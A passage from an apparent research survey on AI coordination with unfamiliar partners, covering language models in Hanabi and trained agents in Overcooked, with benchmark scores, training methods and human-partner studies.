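| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.2 | 9.4 | 7.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 6.6 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.6 |

DeepSeek R1 scored 6.0 with two players and 16.0 with three, a performance Yao and colleagues call erratic. In the 2026 study it scored 14.2 with two players, using the Watson prompt, which gave it less help. Ramesh and colleagues complain that the earlier paper doesn't report the number of games or the decks used, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

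How a study handles invalid answers may also matter. Yao and colleagues gave a model ten retries after an illegal move and counted the game as a loss if all ten failed. In the later study, DeepSeek models sometimes answered in the wrong format. Ramesh and colleagues advise asking again until the answer is valid or resuming the game from the same point.

The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge reports a third two-player score for R1, 9.91, but R1's partners there were human proxies, and lost games scored zero. A difference of a few points between models from different papers therefore means very little.

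### Mixed teams

Ramesh and colleagues also tried a form of cross-play. Under Mycroft, teams of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Mixed teams of one Grok-3-mini and the rest o4-mini averaged between the two. In five-player games, where Grok-3-mini took only a fifth of the turns, it raised the score by about 1.7 points.

SAD's scores, by contrast, collapsed in cross-play. If Grok-3-mini and o4-mini had used incompatible codes, the mixed team would probably have scored less than either model alone. The two models may have learned the same conventions from human writing, or they may rely so little on conventions that any differences matter little. The scores fit both explanations, and the experiment covers only one pair of models, so Ramesh and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

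### Training a small model

The same study released two datasets from its games and used them to train Qwen3-4B, a small model with about four billion parameters. Imitating games by o3 and Grok-3-mini improved Qwen's Sherlock score by about 21%. It learned, for example, to give hints about 1s early.

Reinforcement learning worked much better. Ramesh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 6,000 positions from o3's games, for which another language model had rated every legal move. On decks it had not trained on, its score rose from about 4.8 to 12.3 points with Sherlock and from about 1.7 to 8.3 with Mycroft. That put it about three points behind o4-mini. The training used recorded positions, so the model got better at Hanabi without having to adapt to a live partner.

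They then tested the trained model on other tasks:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Group Guessing Game, first run | 61.0% | 73.0% |
| Group Guessing Game, second run | 60.5% | 71.5% |
| EventQA, longest texts | 37.2% | 43.6% |
| IFBench, average | 30.9% | 31.5% |
| AIME 2025, average | 48.7% | 50.0% |

In the Group Guessing Game, ten copies of the model each propose a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The copies can't see each other's proposals and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. EventQA tests memory for the order of events in long texts, IFBench tests whether a model follows instructions, and AIME is a mathematics competition.

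None of these tasks involves conflicting interests. The players in the guessing game win or lose together, and the model does the other tasks alone. The results therefore suggest that some of what the model learned carries over to another game with a shared goal, but they don't show how it would treat a partner who wants something different. Even in the guessing game, the model may have learned only to adjust its numbers more steadily, without reasoning about the other copies.

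Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that getting better at modeling other people's beliefs could also help a language model manipulate those people, although their tests gave it no reason to do so.

### Explaining a hint

A final score doesn't show whether a player understood why its partner gave a hint. Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-HANABI*, tried to measure this directly. They tested 14 models in five-player games, with 30 to 50 games per model, and asked for three statements whenever a player gave a hint:

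1. The player giving the hint explains the reason for it.
2. The player receiving the hint says what the reason seems to be.
3. The player giving the hint predicts how the other player will interpret it.

A language model then scores how well these statements match. The score for first-order theory of mind compares the real reason with the receiver's interpretation. The score for second-order theory of mind compares the receiver's interpretation with the prediction of that interpretation.

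Suppose Ana points out Ben's red card because she wants him to play it, but Ben thinks she wants him to keep it. The first-order score is low because Ben has misread her. The second-order score is high if Ana foresaw his mistake and low if she expected him to understand. A finesse depends on this ability to predict how a partner will interpret a hint.

These are some of the results from October 2025, all on a 100-point scale:

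| Model | Game score | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 30.0 | 87.1 | 68.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.6 | 83.8 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 19.6 | 72.6 | 54.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.2 | 81.7 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.5 | 62.0 | 20.7 |

R1's game score of 30 is equivalent to 7.5 out of 25, compared with 13.0 for five players in SPIN-Bench. Game scores correlated more strongly with first-order scores (0.76) than with second-order scores (0.58). Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner correctly matters more for collaboration than predicting how the partner will interpret you.

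The correlations only weakly support that conclusion, because a more capable model is probably better at both explaining hints and playing cards. There are also clear exceptions, such as Llama-3.3-70B, which explained its partners' hints better than Qwen3-30B did but scored less than half as high in the game.

Naming a partner's intention is more direct evidence of theory of mind than winning, since HatBot wins by arithmetic and would have no intention to report. But the partners in this test are copies of the same model, so their statements may match because they describe the same situation in the same way. A player could also give a good explanation and then choose its move for other reasons. Liang and colleagues add that the scores depend on the judge's own reasoning and may be biased. An explanation would be more convincing if the player giving it had an unfamiliar partner and the explanation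 correctly predicted that player's own next move.

Fukushima and colleagues calculate the convention gap from plays alone, so it requires no explanations and would also work for language models. They applied it to people playing with three hand-written agents. Full and Intentional choose hints by reasoning about intent, while Outer does not. Based on the hints' literal content, 38–41% of the cards people played with each agent should have failed. The actual figure was 34.4% with Outer but only 14.4% with one of the other two.

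### Results from late 2026

In the newest study, *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (November 2026), Hayler, Chirra and colleagues object that the earlier Hanabi scores of about 15 relied on deductions supplied to the models and counted points from teams that had lost all their lives. The first objection doesn't apply to Mycroft, where Grok-3-mini still scored 14.9. The second probably matters less for Grok-3-mini, which rarely lost lives, than for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took risks until it had only one life left.

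Hayler and colleagues used a smaller version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks, three hint tokens and one life. Most failures came from mismatched assumptions about conventions. Often the player receiving a hint assumed, as many human players do, that the team would play every card the hint pointed to, but the player giving the hint did not.

They studied the same problem in the cat-and-dog game described earlier, where strangers do best if Alice removes the barrier for a guaranteed 5 points instead of signalling with the light. Gemini 3 Pro noted in its reasoning that any code would be arbitrary, but still decided that "on" meant "cat". GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "on" naturally meant "dog". Both models fluently explained what their partner must be thinking, but their explanations contradicted each other.

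Newer models did not reliably do better. GPT-5.2 removed the barrier about 75% of the time. These are the rates for three later models at different levels of reasoning effort:

| Model | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 11% |

Hayler and colleagues also told models that their partner was an identical copy. A model that consistently found the same code natural could then have used it and scored 10. GPT-5.2 almost stopped removing the barrier, but it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light.

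A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions largely solved the one-round game. With it, every pairing of four models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.5, scored exactly 5. The instruction did not raise scores in the small Hanabi, and it lowered them in a ten-round version of the signalling game. Without it, copies of GPT-5.2 averaged about 83 points in the ten-round version, mostly by settling on a code as they played. With the instruction, they took the safe option every round and scored 50.

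These failures could come from poor reasoning about the partner or from not noticing that no shared code exists, and Hayler and colleagues say their experiments can't separate the two. The models did much better at Hint-Guess, a game in which one player shows a card to help another pick the right card from a hand. Sometimes the best card to show has nothing in common with the target, and the guesser has to work out why the partner chose it. The models performed about as well as people and used the same strategies. The models can evidently make some inferences about a partner's choices, at least when the cards suggest an answer.

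## Overcooked with human partners

Both cooks in Overcooked see the whole kitchen, unlike Hanabi players, who see different cards and have to tell each other what they see. But the cooks move at the same time, so neither knows what the other is about to do. A cook who guesses wrong may block a narrow passage or fetch a dish nobody needs. Carroll and colleagues built their version of the game to test how trained agents handle this uncertainty with a human partner.

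### The kitchen

The kitchen is a small grid with counters, pots, a serving area and dispensers that never run out of onions or dishes. At each time step, a cook moves one tile up, down, left or right, stands still, or interacts with whatever is in front of it, for example by putting an onion on a counter. A soup takes three onions and cooks for 20 time steps. A cook then puts it in a dish and carries it to the serving area. Both cooks receive 20 points for each soup. To speed up training, agents also earn small rewards for useful steps, such as putting an onion in a pot, but these shrink to zero as training goes on.

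Most studies use some or all of the same five layouts:

| Layout | Kitchen | What the cooks have to coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small room | Keeping out of each other's way |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Two rooms, one with the onions close to the pots and one with the serving area close to them | Who fills the pots and who serves |
| Coordination Ring | A narrow loop | Whether both walk clockwise or anticlockwise |
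| Forced Coordination | Onions and dishes in one room, pots and serving area in the other | Passing everything across the counter at the right time |
| Counter Circuit | A longer loop around a central counter | Passing onions over the counter instead of carrying them round |

Forced Coordination is the only layout in which neither cook can serve a soup alone. In the other four, a team can score some points with very little coordination, as long as the cooks don't block each other.

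### Practising with a model of human play

Carroll and colleagues recorded between 12 and 17 games between pairs of people on each layout. They split the recordings in half and trained one imitator on each half. Agents could practise with the first imitator. The second, the human proxy, was only for testing. They compared an ordinary self-play agent with three others:

- **Population-based training:** three agents train with one another, and altered copies of the best one regularly replace the worst.
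- **Human-aware training:** on most layouts, the agent starts in self-play and gradually switches to practising with the first imitator.
- **Imitation:** the first imitator plays as it is.

The self-play and population agents scored very well when paired with copies of themselves but far worse with the human proxy, and struggled to match even the imitator. The human-aware agent did much better with the proxy. The proxy's mistakes explain only part of the drop, because an agent trained with the proxy scored far higher with it.

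A model of the partner can also do harm if it is slightly wrong. On two layouts, Carroll and colleagues tested a program that planned its moves using a model of its partner. It played well with the proxy when its model was an exact copy of the proxy, but when its model was the first imitator, the two often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five layouts with one kind of agent. The human-aware agent scored significantly higher overall than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01), but its advantage was smaller than in simulation. It led on three layouts and roughly tied with the better of the other two agents on the rest. The researchers suggest that the imitators were poor models of people in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where they scored well below human players. People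 also adapted to the agents, which the proxy couldn't do. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always took the same route to deliver a soup, even when someone was standing in the way, and people learned to move aside.

The result also depends on which games are included. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games, including some in which the person did nothing and many in which the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With all the data included, the advantage over self-play just missed significance (p = 0.06). Carroll and colleagues suspect that the participants in the removed games, who knew that their partner was an AI, wanted to see where it would fail. A shared reward determines what a trained agent aims for, but a person may have other aims and receive the same points without trying to earn them, as these participants did.

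The self-play agents failed mostly because they were rigid. In Asymmetric Advantages they used only one of the two pots, and waited for the person to empty it while the person was filling the other. In Coordination Ring they usually relied on everyone walking in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The human-aware agent used both pots and sometimes followed the person's choice of route.

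Carroll and colleagues also considered a simpler explanation, that the imitator's erratic play exposed the agent to more situations and its resemblance to people didn't matter. They thought this unlikely, but suggested training one agent on many different kitchens to test it.

### Fictitious Co-Play

Human recordings are expensive to collect, and it turned out that agents could do well with people without them. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced Fictitious Co-Play, which replaces the human model with a varied set of artificial partners:

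1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play. Since they never meet, they can settle on different habits, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise.
2. Keep three saved copies of each agent: one from before training, one from the point where it earned half its final reward, and the finished one. This gives 96 partners, from beginners to experts.
3. Freeze these partners so that they stop learning.
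4. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from the pool. The partners can't adapt to the new agent, so it has to adapt to them.

If $S(\pi, \rho, m)$ is the average score of agent $\pi$ with partner $\rho$ in kitchen $m$, and $P$ is the pool of partners, the new agent maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\rho \sim P}\left[S(\pi, \rho, m)\right]$$

Including the half-trained and untrained copies in the pool greatly improved the new agent's results. With a human proxy, its team delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when the pool contained only finished agents. With an untrained partner that acted at random, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. Increasing the pool from 32 agents to 128 made little difference, raising the result with the human proxy to 10.8 soups.

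Strouse and colleagues then asked 114 people to play 20 one-minute games each, four on every layout, and to say after every two games which partner they preferred. People delivered significantly more soups with a Fictitious Co-Play agent than with a self-play agent, an agent from a population that trained together, or an agent trained with a human model (p < 0.001 for each). They also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to all three, though only narrowly to the one trained with a human model (p = 0.047). That human model was built from half of the five games recorded on each layout. The study therefore shows that training with varied artificial partners can work better than training with a model based on a small human dataset, but a larger dataset might have done better.

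The agents' movements fit these results. The Fictitious Co-Play agent moved more than the others on every layout except Forced Coordination, which suggests that it got stuck behind people less often. One participant said that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way". In kitchens with two pots, the Fictitious Co-Play agent used both about equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

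Participants earned ten cents for every dish served, so they had a reason to pursue the same goal as the agent. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires a known, fixed reward and doesn't teach an agent to infer what people prefer. If people approach a task in a way the reward doesn't capture, the agent may be a poor partner.

### A partner who prefers tomatoes

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) showed how Fictitious Co-Play can fail in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*. They designed a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where a soup can be made from three onions or three tomatoes. The tomatoes are further away, so onion soup is the faster way to score. Every partner in the training pool learned to make only onion soup, and so did the final agent. If a person starts a tomato soup, this agent adds an onion, and the mixed soup scores nothing.

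The pool contains partners with different habits and levels of skill, but all of them want the same thing. Yu and colleagues therefore trained partners that want something else. They gave each partner a hidden reward,

$$R_w(s, a_1, a_2) = w \cdot \phi(s, a_1, a_2)$$

where $\phi$ records which events happen when the cooks take actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ in state $s$, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and the weights $w$ set how much the partner likes or dislikes each event. They drew the weights at random. For each set of weights, they trained a partner to maximise its hidden reward alongside an agent that maximised the ordinary score. They then kept the partners whose behavior differed most, mixed them with partners that wanted the ordinary score, and trained the final agent with this pool.

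With a scripted partner that only puts tomatoes in pots, the new agent scored 277.9 points, while Fictitious Co-Play scored 15.6 and the two other methods scored 20.1 and 23.3. The new method made much less difference with Carroll and colleagues' human models, which cover only kitchens with onions and, according to Yu and colleagues, a narrow range of human behavior.

Sixty people took part in the human study, with a separate group for each of five layouts. They first played freely and ranked the agents by helpfulness, and clearly preferred the new one. Yu and colleagues then asked them to score as high as possible. In these games on the Distant Tomato layout, the new agent put the wrong ingredient in a pot 0.21 times per game, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for the others. It was also the only agent that ever added a tomato to a pot that needed one. When people chose to cook onions, it scored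 about as well as the others, so learning to help with tomatoes had done little to lower its onion scores.

This is the closest the standard game comes to players with different preferences. In the first stage of training, the two cooks have different reward functions. But the agent that plays with people is still an assistant, because it has no preference between the soups. It earns points for any valid order. Once its partner has started a tomato soup, it earns more by helping to finish that soup than by ruining it, so the partner doesn't have to persuade it or offer it anything in return.

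Bargaining would require both cooks to care which soup they made. Suppose one earned 20 points for an onion soup and 5 for a tomato soup, and the other earned the reverse. Both would rather make either soup than ruin the pot, but each would want the other to give way. They might take turns, or one might threaten to spoil every tomato soup until the other switched to onions. The final agent in Yu and colleagues' study never practises bargaining, since its training partners are frozen and can't respond to an offer or a threat. It learns to go along with what its partner is doing, which a stubborn partner could presumably take advantage of in a game with conflicting interests.

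### Training across many kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, ran an experiment much like the one Carroll and colleagues had suggested. They wrote a generator that can produce about $10^{17}$ solvable kitchens by taking the walls of a standard layout and moving the pots, dispensers and serving areas around. They then trained an agent by ordinary self-play in a constantly changing selection of these kitchens. If $M$ is the set of kitchens, the agent maximises

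$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim M}\left[S(\pi, \pi, m)\right]$$

Jha and colleagues expected the agent to get better at working with unfamiliar partners even though it practises only with itself. An agent that always trains in one kitchen can memorise a sequence such as walking to the third tile and interacting. That sequence is useless in a new kitchen, so an agent that trains in many has to learn what the task involves, along with habits that work almost anywhere, such as keeping out of its partner's way.

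The agent trained without the five standard layouts and was then tested with 80 people, 40 each in Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring. It outscored agents trained on the test layouts by self-play or Fictitious Co-Play, but scored lower than E3T, which had also trained on them. E3T makes the training partner partly random and teaches the agent to predict what the partner will do.

People nevertheless rated the cross-environment agent higher than E3T. They found it the most adaptable and least frustrating, and it collided with them less often. Its ratings advantage over E3T was statistically significant with extra practice in the test kitchen. Jha and colleagues think the lower score and higher ratings may have the same cause, because an agent that steps aside and follows a person's plan will score less when the plan is bad. The Hanabi players who preferred SmartBot also judged a partner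 by more than the score.

It is less certain how well the method works with other agents. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran it in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, pairing agents from separate training runs. Fictitious Co-Play scored higher than the method on three of the four layouts they reported in detail, including 107 to 52 in Counter Circuit, whereas Jha and colleagues had found that the method scored higher on average. Kang and colleagues' own method trains partners to avoid certain situations, which forces them to find other ways of doing the task. In their study with 40 people, it scored highest on all five layouts, had the fewest collisions per delivery and got the best ratings for smooth coordination.

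### Varied kitchens and varied partners

Jha and colleagues had also tried to vary the kitchens and the partners together, without much success. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, made the combination work. They first trained several self-play agents, each across many kitchens, and saved early, middle and late copies. Then they trained a new agent with these partners, again across many kitchens:

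$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim M,\; \rho \sim P}\left[S(\pi, \rho, m)\right]$$

During training, the new agent also had to predict the kitchen's next state from what it had seen so far and its own next action. The next state also depends on what the partner does, so good predictions require some information about the partner. Without this task, the agent performed clearly worse with unfamiliar agents.

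The partners had different conventions despite their varied training. From the same position in Coordination Ring, some preferred to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. Because varying the kitchen doesn't remove these arbitrary habits, the new agent has reason to practise with several partners.

Zhang and colleagues tested the new agent and five others with 73 people. Each person was assigned either the Counter Circuit or the Coordination Ring layout and played one short game with each agent, in random order. The other agents were Jha and colleagues' cross-environment agent, a Fictitious Co-Play agent and three agents trained with other methods that use varied partners or reward an agent for identifying them. The new agent scored significantly higher than all the others on both layouts, although it had never trained on either and four of the others had. People also rated it the most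 adaptable, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way.

The comparison didn't include any agent trained on human data, or E3T, which had outscored the cross-environment agent in the earlier study. It also left out Kang and colleagues' method, so the two best results of 2026 come from separate experiments and don't show which method is better.

Nearly all these studies pair one person with one agent. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) tested teams of two people and one agent, with 30 participants. In these teams, the agent also has to fit in with whatever the two people have already worked out between themselves. Sheng and Paleja's agent learns to steer the team towards patterns of play that have scored well before, and it outperformed the comparison methods.

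### Estimating a partner's skill

To examine what their agent represents about its partner, Zhang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict from the agent's internal state whether the partner was an early, middle or late copy. The classifier did better than chance and became more accurate as the game went on. It found no such information in the cross-environment agent. In games with people, the participants it classed as late copies reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, though its labels matched reported experience only loosely.

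The agent also acts differently with partners of different skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it is holding an onion, the upper pot contains two onions and the right-hand pot contains one. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually drops its onion in the right-hand pot, which is closer, and leaves the partner to add the next one. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to add the third onion to the upper pot so that at least one soup starts cooking. The kitchen looks the same in both cases, so the agent must be using what it saw the partner do earlier.

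The agent adapts to its partner, but this falls short of theory of mind. A cook could judge a partner's skill by counting wasted steps, without knowing what the partner believes or wants. Zhang and colleagues didn't alter the agent's internal estimate of skill to see whether its choices would change, so the agent may be responding to something that accompanies skill, such as how often the partner stands still.

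An agent in the standard kitchens has little else to infer about its partner. Both cooks can see everything, so the agent doesn't need to work out what its partner knows. It doesn't need to work out its partner's goal either, since the partners in Zhang and colleagues' pool all learned to maximise the same score. It could still infer intentions, such as which pot the partner is heading for. The agent predicts people's next movements better than chance, but many movements are easy to predict from the situation alone, since a cook carrying an onion usually walks to a pot. Zhang and colleagues say that the internal state captures broad skill, not the specific actions a partner intends.

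*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) presents a language-model agent that estimates how many steps of reasoning about others its partner takes. A level 0 partner doesn't model anyone else, a level 1 partner assumes it is playing with someone at level 0, and so on. In Overcooked, the agent judged both a planning program and a population-trained agent to be mostly level 0. The paper concludes that, from this agent's perspective, neither has genuine theory of mind. But it also notes that partners at levels 0 and 2 sometimes make the same move, so behavior in these kitchens can't always show whether a partner reasons about others.

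A more informative test would give the partner a false belief, for instance by hiding that a pot is already full, and check whether the agent allows for the mistake. This requires a version of the game in which the cooks see different things, such as the newer OvercookedV2.

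## Overcooked with independently trained partners

Two agents from separate training runs can each cook well with a copy of themselves and still serve almost nothing together. They may have incompatible conventions, such as walking round the kitchen in opposite directions. Or the new partner may create situations that an agent has never seen, such as a plate left on an unusual counter, and make it fail even though their habits don't conflict. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) separates these two causes from a third, that training may have produced a poor player.

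Only a clash of conventions is strictly a coordination problem, because an agent working alone could also fail in an unfamiliar situation. The distinction affects many studies, since Zhang and colleagues count over 700 papers that use Overcooked to study zero-shot coordination. Gessler and colleagues became suspicious after playing with agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online. When a person left plates on several counters in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, the agents stood in corners or kept putting down and picking up the same onion.

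### The Button Game

Gessler and colleagues show how unfamiliarity alone can cause failure with the Button Game, a variant of the cat-and-dog game described earlier. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of $N$ buttons, numbered from 0. Each button controls two light bulbs, and pressing button $a$ lights bulb number

$$2a + b$$

where $b$ is 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog. Bob sees which bulb is lit and guesses the animal, for 10 or −10 points as before.

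An even-numbered bulb means a cat whichever button Alice presses, so the players have nothing to agree on. But suppose Alice always presses button 3. Bob then sees only bulbs 6 and 7 during training, and learns that 6 means "cat" and 7 means "dog". If he later meets an Alice who always presses button 1, he sees bulb 2 or 3 and hasn't learned what either means.

Agents from ten pairs trained by self-play succeeded with their own partners but failed with partners from the other pairs. Gessler and colleagues also trained a Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random. This Bob saw every bulb in training and scored perfectly with all ten of the other Alices. Wider experience wouldn't have solved the original cat-and-dog game, where different Alices use the light to mean opposite things.

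### Training from other pairs' situations

To find out how much of the problem in Overcooked comes from unfamiliar situations, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten with a modified version. The modified training repeated these steps ten times:

1. Play games with every pairing of the ten agents.
2. Save every tenth state from those games in a shared collection.
3. Train each agent with a copy of itself, starting each game from a state drawn at random from the collection.

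Both groups trained for the same number of steps. No agent ever trained with another, but in the modified version each had to carry on from situations that other pairs had created. The researchers call this state augmentation. These are the average scores on the three layouts where ordinary self-play left a large gap between self-play and cross-play:

| Layout | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Gap | Augmented: self-play | Augmented: cross-play | Gap |
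|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |

On the other two layouts, Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, ordinary self-play left a gap of at most 2 points.

Gessler and colleagues conclude that the gap comes mostly from poor coverage of possible states, and that Overcooked is therefore unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. The evidence is strong for Forced Coordination, where the gap shrank by 87%. It shrank by 58% in Counter Circuit and by only 40% in Coordination Ring.

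However, the gap in Coordination Ring understates the improvement. Cross-play scores more than doubled, and no pairing failed completely. Self-play scores also rose, because some agents found faster ways of cooking that earned around 300 points. A fast agent may score less with a slow partner even if their conventions are compatible, so differences in skill could explain part of the remaining 71-point gap.

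The experiment may also overstate the importance of unfamiliarity, because all ten agents drew their starting states from the same collection and so their training runs were not fully independent. If most of the saved games showed cooks walking clockwise, for instance, every agent would practise from positions that suit walking clockwise. The agents might then have converged on similar conventions without training together. Testing them with partners from outside the group would help to rule this out.

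### Conventions in the standard kitchens

Agents do form different habits in these kitchens. Besides the split between clockwise and anticlockwise routes described earlier, Zhang and colleagues found another in Counter Circuit. When holding an onion just below the right-hand pot, some agents tend to put it in that pot, while others tend to keep moving left. But a different habit doesn't necessarily cause a failure, because a capable partner can see where the onion went and adjust.

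Kang and colleagues studied a game where agents' habits conflict more severely. Four agents start in the middle of a small grid and must reach four different goals. They can divide the goals in 24 ways, and separate training runs can settle on different ones. Ordinary self-play agents scored 990 with the partners they trained with but only 77 with partners they hadn't trained with. Agents trained with Kang and colleagues' method, which uses partners that avoid certain states, scored 957 with partners they hadn't trained with. Because the agents can all see each other, one that has met enough different partners can learn to notice which goal a partner is heading for and choose another.

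A low cross-play score can therefore mean either that conventions clashed or that an agent simply didn't know what to do. A more informative test is whether any single policy could play well with all the partners. One can in the Button Game, and also in the four-goal game if it responds to what the others are doing. In a single round of the cat-and-dog game, no policy can learn the meaning of the light in time, so the players have to avoid relying on it.

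The size of the gap also depends heavily on how researchers train their agents. Kang and colleagues and Gessler and colleagues both trained ordinary self-play agents with independent PPO, and the two groups' agents had nearly equal self-play scores in Forced Coordination. In cross-play, however, Kang and colleagues' agents averaged only 10 points, while Gessler and colleagues' averaged 138. A smaller gap does not always mean a higher cross-play score. In Kang and colleagues' version of Counter Circuit, Fictitious Co-Play scored 103 in self-play and 107 in cross-play, while Kang and colleagues' own method had a gap of 78 points but scored 168 in cross-play.

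One training setting makes a particularly large difference. PPO usually includes a small bonus for keeping an agent's choices random, measured by their entropy:

$$\text{Ent}(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a) \log \pi(a)$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability of choosing action $a$, and the entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) raised the weight on this bonus to as much as 0.5. The earlier Overcooked studies they knew of had used weights between 0.005 and 0.1. After training, they removed the randomness by having agents always take their most likely action. With enough weight on the bonus, cross-play scores matched self-play scores in the standard kitchens.

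They explain the effect with a game in which two players each choose A, B or C. The players earn 2 if both choose A or both choose B, −2 if one chooses A and the other B, and 1 if either chooses C. Self-play pairs settle on A or on B, and players from different pairs can then lose 2 when matched together. If a player instead expects its partner to choose A and B equally often, choosing A or B earns 0 on average, so C is better. A large entropy bonus keeps the agents from committing to A or B early in training, and they learn to choose C.

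In an idealised setting, Forkel and colleagues prove that with a large enough bonus, training leads to the same joint policy wherever it starts. The method also works in two-player Hanabi, where raising the bonus's weight from 0.01 to 0.05 increased cross-play scores from 15.45 to 24.45 and barely changed self-play scores. But too much randomness can prevent agents from learning good strategies that rely on a partner. In a version of the cat-and-dog game where showing Bob the animal costs 8 points, Alice learned to end the game for 1 point instead of showing him the animal for a total of 2, because she couldn't count on him to guess correctly.

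These results don't show which explanation is right for Overcooked, because random actions both discourage arbitrary conventions and expose the agents to more situations during training.

### Hidden recipes

Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 so that experience of more situations would not be enough for agents to coordinate with independently trained partners. The kitchens have several ingredients, and each game starts with a random recipe. Only a cook standing near the recipe indicator can see which dish to make. In the main experiments, cooks see two cells in each direction and start in random positions. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. Without that penalty, a cook that could reach everything might ignore its partner and alternate between the two possible dishes.

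Restricted sight alone didn't cause much trouble. After the researchers improved the network and gave it a memory, self-play agents did well in versions of the five original kitchens with limited views. What makes the new kitchens harder is that one cook knows something the other needs, which Ellis and colleagues call meaningful partial observability. The kitchens come in three kinds, each with a simple layout and a more complex one:

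- **Grounded Coordination:** one cook sees the recipe and the other prepares the dish. The first can pay a small cost to press a button that displays the recipe to both. This is a longer version of the cat-and-dog game.
- **Test-Time Protocol Formation:** there is no such button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct.
- **Demo Cook:** there is neither a button nor feedback, but the informed cook can show the recipe by putting the right ingredient in a pot.

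In the second kind, strangers have to form an agreement during play. The informed cook might put an onion on a counter as a signal. Its partner can't yet know what the signal means, so it guesses and delivers a dish. If both cooks remember the signal and whether the delivery was correct, they can use the signal reliably from then on. An agent that can't adjust its behavior to the outcome depends on its partner already using the same code. Copies of GPT-5.2 formed this kind of agreement in the ten-round signalling game described earlier.

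These are the average cross-play scores that Gessler and colleagues report:

| Layout | Self-play | State augmentation | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
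| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

The self-play agents scored roughly 145 to 195 points with their own partners. Many of them used private codes, such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter. With independently trained partners, some stopped working and others kept delivering the wrong dish. The negative averages are worse than the score of 0 that a team would get by doing nothing.

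Other-Play, which here swapped the names of the two recipe ingredients, usually reduced the losses but didn't give the agents another way to share the recipe. Fictitious Co-Play scored best in all four layouts of the first two kinds, but its scores were still low. Its agents were weak even in self-play, and Gessler and colleagues note that a larger pool than the eight partners they used might have helped. They expected Off-Belief Learning to do well in the Grounded Coordination kitchens by using the button, but didn't test it.

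State augmentation made little difference in most of these kitchens, so unfamiliar situations can't be the main problem there. The exception is the simple Demo Cook layout, where state augmentation raised the average from 36 to 112 and did much better than Other-Play. An onion in the pot is strong evidence that the recipe needs onions, so the cooks need a private code less. They can also trust that evidence because, as in Hanabi, the players share a score and have no reason to mislead each other.

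### Newer methods for reaching agreement

Preventing arbitrary conventions can leave independently trained partners with nothing to coordinate on. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) show this in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a game in which two players must pick the same card out of five. The program scrambles the colours and positions separately for each player. Other-Play agents can't settle on "always pick red" and have no other way to agree, so they match about as often as they would by chance.

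Their method, MATE, builds on Other-Play. It lets each agent see which parts of the scene its partner's network is focusing on, much as people follow each other's gaze. It also trains agents to focus on relevant objects and to follow their partner's focus. In the card game, MATE agents matched 87% of the time with partners they had trained with and 82% with independently trained partners. Performance with independently trained partners fell to chance when the researchers removed any one of Other-Play, the view of the partner's focus, or the training on relevant objects.

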